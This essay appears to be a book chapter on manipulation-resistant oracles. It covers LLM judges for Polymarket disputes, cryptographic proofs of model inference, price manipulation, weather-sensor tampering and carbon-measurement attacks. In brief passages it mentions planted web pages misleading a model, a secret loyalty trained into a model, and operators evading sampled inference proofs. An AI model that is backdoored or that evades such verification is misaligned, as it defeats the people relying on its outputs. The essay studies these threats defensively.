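An AI investigator would be cheaper than a human one and might have no bets of its own. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave 259 disputed Polymarket cases to five models with web search. They told the models to use only information available before UMA's decision, ran each model three times per case and took its majority answer.

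| Model | Agreed with UMA's decision | Gave the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These rates measure agreement with UMA's voters, not with the truth. Voters sometimes have bets on the disputes they decide, and a model that always agreed with them would reproduce any false result they had approved. A model may also have found reports of the decision despite its instructions. Wen and colleagues don't give the score of a judge that always answered "no", which could be high if most disputes ended in "no". A model can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4o Search Preview usually repeated its answer but agreed with UMA least often.

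The models were poor at predicting which bets would lead to disputes. Half the bets in the test set had been disputed, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The four models were right between 40 and 57 percent of the time. A city could not have relied on them to decide in advance which questions needed closer checks.

Ordinary questions are easier to score against a known answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a Chainlink Labs study in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.2 percent for the answers people proposed to UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that Chainlink's system was 99.7 percent accurate on sports but only 84 to 85 percent accurate on politics and cryptocurrency. UMA's bot is about 90 percent accurate and costs half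 a cent per question. GPT-4o is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so newer judges would probably make fewer mistakes. These figures don't measure how a judge performs when someone is trying to deceive it.

*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal from Gensyn, which develops such systems, would have a model give the first answer and let token holders overturn it only by a large majority. Fixing the model and its prompt before betting opens is meant to stop bets from influencing the answer. Gensyn recommends a threshold of 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate, so overturning a model that errs 5 percent of the time would take 95 percent of the votes.

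That makes a correct answer very hard to overturn, but it also lets an attacker with just over 5 percent of the votes block the correction of a wrong one. At GPT-4o's error rate, the attacker would need about 11 percent. Gensyn reports that the holder who forced through the false result on Ukraine's minerals had more than 25 percent of UMA's tokens. A fixed model can also still read planted web pages, a problem Gensyn leaves for later work.

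### Proving which model ran

The city may suspect that an operator changed the model's forecast or secretly used another model. A cryptographic proof can address this by showing that a stated model, given stated inputs, produced the report. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing whether a flood will come.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator splits the model's computation into chunks and seals the numbers that pass between them, so that it can't change them later. The operator must then prove that a randomly chosen set of chunks is correct. It must also prove the chunks that handle the prompt and the answer, so simply changing the model's answer from 20 percent to 70 would fail.

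Llama-2-70B had 163 chunks, and the operator proved the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to verify. A single false chunk in the middle has a 3 in 161 chance of being selected, or 1.9 percent. With $5,000 at stake, that deters bribes up to about $93. If the operator cheated in the same way each time, 37 independent audits would have a 50 percent chance of catching it, and 160 would have a 95 percent chance.

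An operator that controls the draw can cheat by sealing repeatedly until the draw misses the false chunk. Each attempt took Lim and Yong an eightieth of a second on the small model GPT-2. Someone else therefore has to supply the random numbers, after the operator has committed to a single seal. The proof also covers a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In one test, this version chose the same next token as the original about 85 percent of the time.

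Rerunning the model is less secure in theory but much simpler. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare an operator's output with that of a trusted copy started from the same random seed, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a version compressed to 4 bits per number. If the city chooses the seed and accepts only one run, an operator also can't run the forecaster a hundred times and submit the highest forecast.

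Auditing a service's requests at random works against widespread cheating but not against a rare bribe. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and an audit of one of those requests has only a 1 percent chance of catching the cheating. About 3,000 audits then give a 95 percent chance of detection. At the same catch rate, a provider that distorts one request in a million would require about 300 million audits. The city should therefore ask for a proof of the flood forecast itself instead of relying on random audits.

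Even a perfect proof shows only that the stated model produced the output from the given inputs. The proof would still pass if the firm had planted false river records or somebody had trained a secret loyalty into the model. It can expose edited instructions if it covers the full prompt and the city reads that prompt, but it can't show that the operator chose the river data fairly.

### Moving the price that settles the bet

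An outside party can also corrupt the evidence used to check a report, rather than the report itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if the price of Bitcoin is no lower at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In the paper's model, a manipulator buys the contract, then buys the asset just before the deadline to push up its price. She does this only some of the time, because dealers raise the price less in response to a late purchase when they think it is more likely to come from a manipulator.

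The trading data fit this account. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on the large exchange Binance rose by about 50 percent in the ten seconds before each deadline. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, and about a quarter of the price movement in those cases reversed within ten seconds. Price movement caused by genuine news would have lasted. The researchers labelled the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When late trading in those windows went against a side that had seemed at least 90 percent certain to win, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows.

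The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, with profits of $8.2 million in manipulated windows over two months. They selected these accounts by profit and had no direct evidence of intent, so some may have been lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the result only a sixth as much as before. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Part of that fall could be because the accounts had been lucky earlier, but the unusual trading pattern also largely disappeared, and the researchers found no sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute. A city that penalises forecasters according to a river's level could similarly use a day's average rather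 than one reading at noon.

### Tampering with a measurement

Averaging over time helps less if somebody can tamper with the instrument. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose to 22°C on 6 April 2026 and reached 22°C again nine days later. Polymarket users won $14,000 and $20,000 on those readings. France's weather agency filed a complaint about tampering. Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause.

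According to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), the sensor stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence and with no camera monitoring. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another airport, so its Paris bets still depended on a single instrument.

Several instruments are safer only if tampering affects them differently. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, prove a version of this for landowners who earn credits for carbon stored in soil. Drying the soil before a measurement makes most prediction models overestimate its carbon. Each reading is

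reading = true carbon + sensitivity × manipulation + noise

Suppose the true value is 20, the manipulation is 5, and two models have sensitivities of 1 and 0.4. Without noise, their readings are 25 and 22. The gap of 3 equals 0.6 times the manipulation, so the buyer can work out that the manipulation was 5 and the true value 20. If both models had a sensitivity of 1, both readings would be 25, the same as for an honest landowner with richer soil. Taking the median wouldn't help, because every reading would be wrong by the same amount.

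Real readings are noisy. Song and colleagues calibrated eight models on 37,280 European soil samples and found that their estimate of the manipulation had a typical error of 18 grams of carbon per kilogram, nearly as large as the median carbon content of 20. They then calculated the deposit a landowner would have to risk from the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, as in the deterrence condition above, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

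| Manipulation, compared with the true value | Chance of detection | Deposit needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7% | 36.8 |
| 50% | 13.7% | 11.5 |
| 100% | 29.4% | 4.1 |

On one hectare, a 20 percent manipulation would gain the landowner $483 and require a deposit of $17,785. Small lies require the largest deposits relative to their gain because they are hard to distinguish from noise. The buyer could instead pay according to the corrected estimate, which removes both the gain from drying the soil and the need for a deposit. But that estimate has an average error of 57 percent when the landowner is honest, compared with 24 percent for a weighted average of the readings.

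The researchers simulated the effect of moisture because no public data compare the same soils wet and dry. Their guarantee covers only one known kind of tampering. A landowner who found a treatment that shifted all eight models about equally would escape detection, as would a group that controlled every model's report and raised them all together.

### Questions with no observable answer

Some disputes remain after everyone has seen the evidence. Wen and colleagues describe a bet, with more than $200 million in trading, on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders had the photographs but disagreed about what counts as a suit, and UMA's voters decided "no". Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million bet on peace with Iran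 became stuck in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace.

Better wording can turn some of these into questions of fact. The Wall Street Journal notes that Polymarket routinely issues clarifications to prevent disputes. For the cracked levee, the city could define "safe" by a maximum crack depth and a minimum soil strength, then have two laboratories measure both. This protects the measurements, but whoever chooses the limits still makes a judgement, and the construction firm could bribe that person instead.

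*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting participants submit evidence as well as bets, and settling the question from what they submit. In its main example, participants supply test questions to determine which of two language models is better. This replaces a vote with evidence that others can inspect. But it would also give the firm a reason to submit many accurate facts that all favour a new levee, and checking each fact would not reveal what the firm had left out.

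The city can still check how the judges worked by requiring them to state their standard before they see the evidence, disclose their interests and publish their reasons. These rules make crude favouritism harder to hide. But if honest engineers would disagree about whether the levee is safe, an engineer bribed by the firm can call it unsafe without saying anything a check could prove false.
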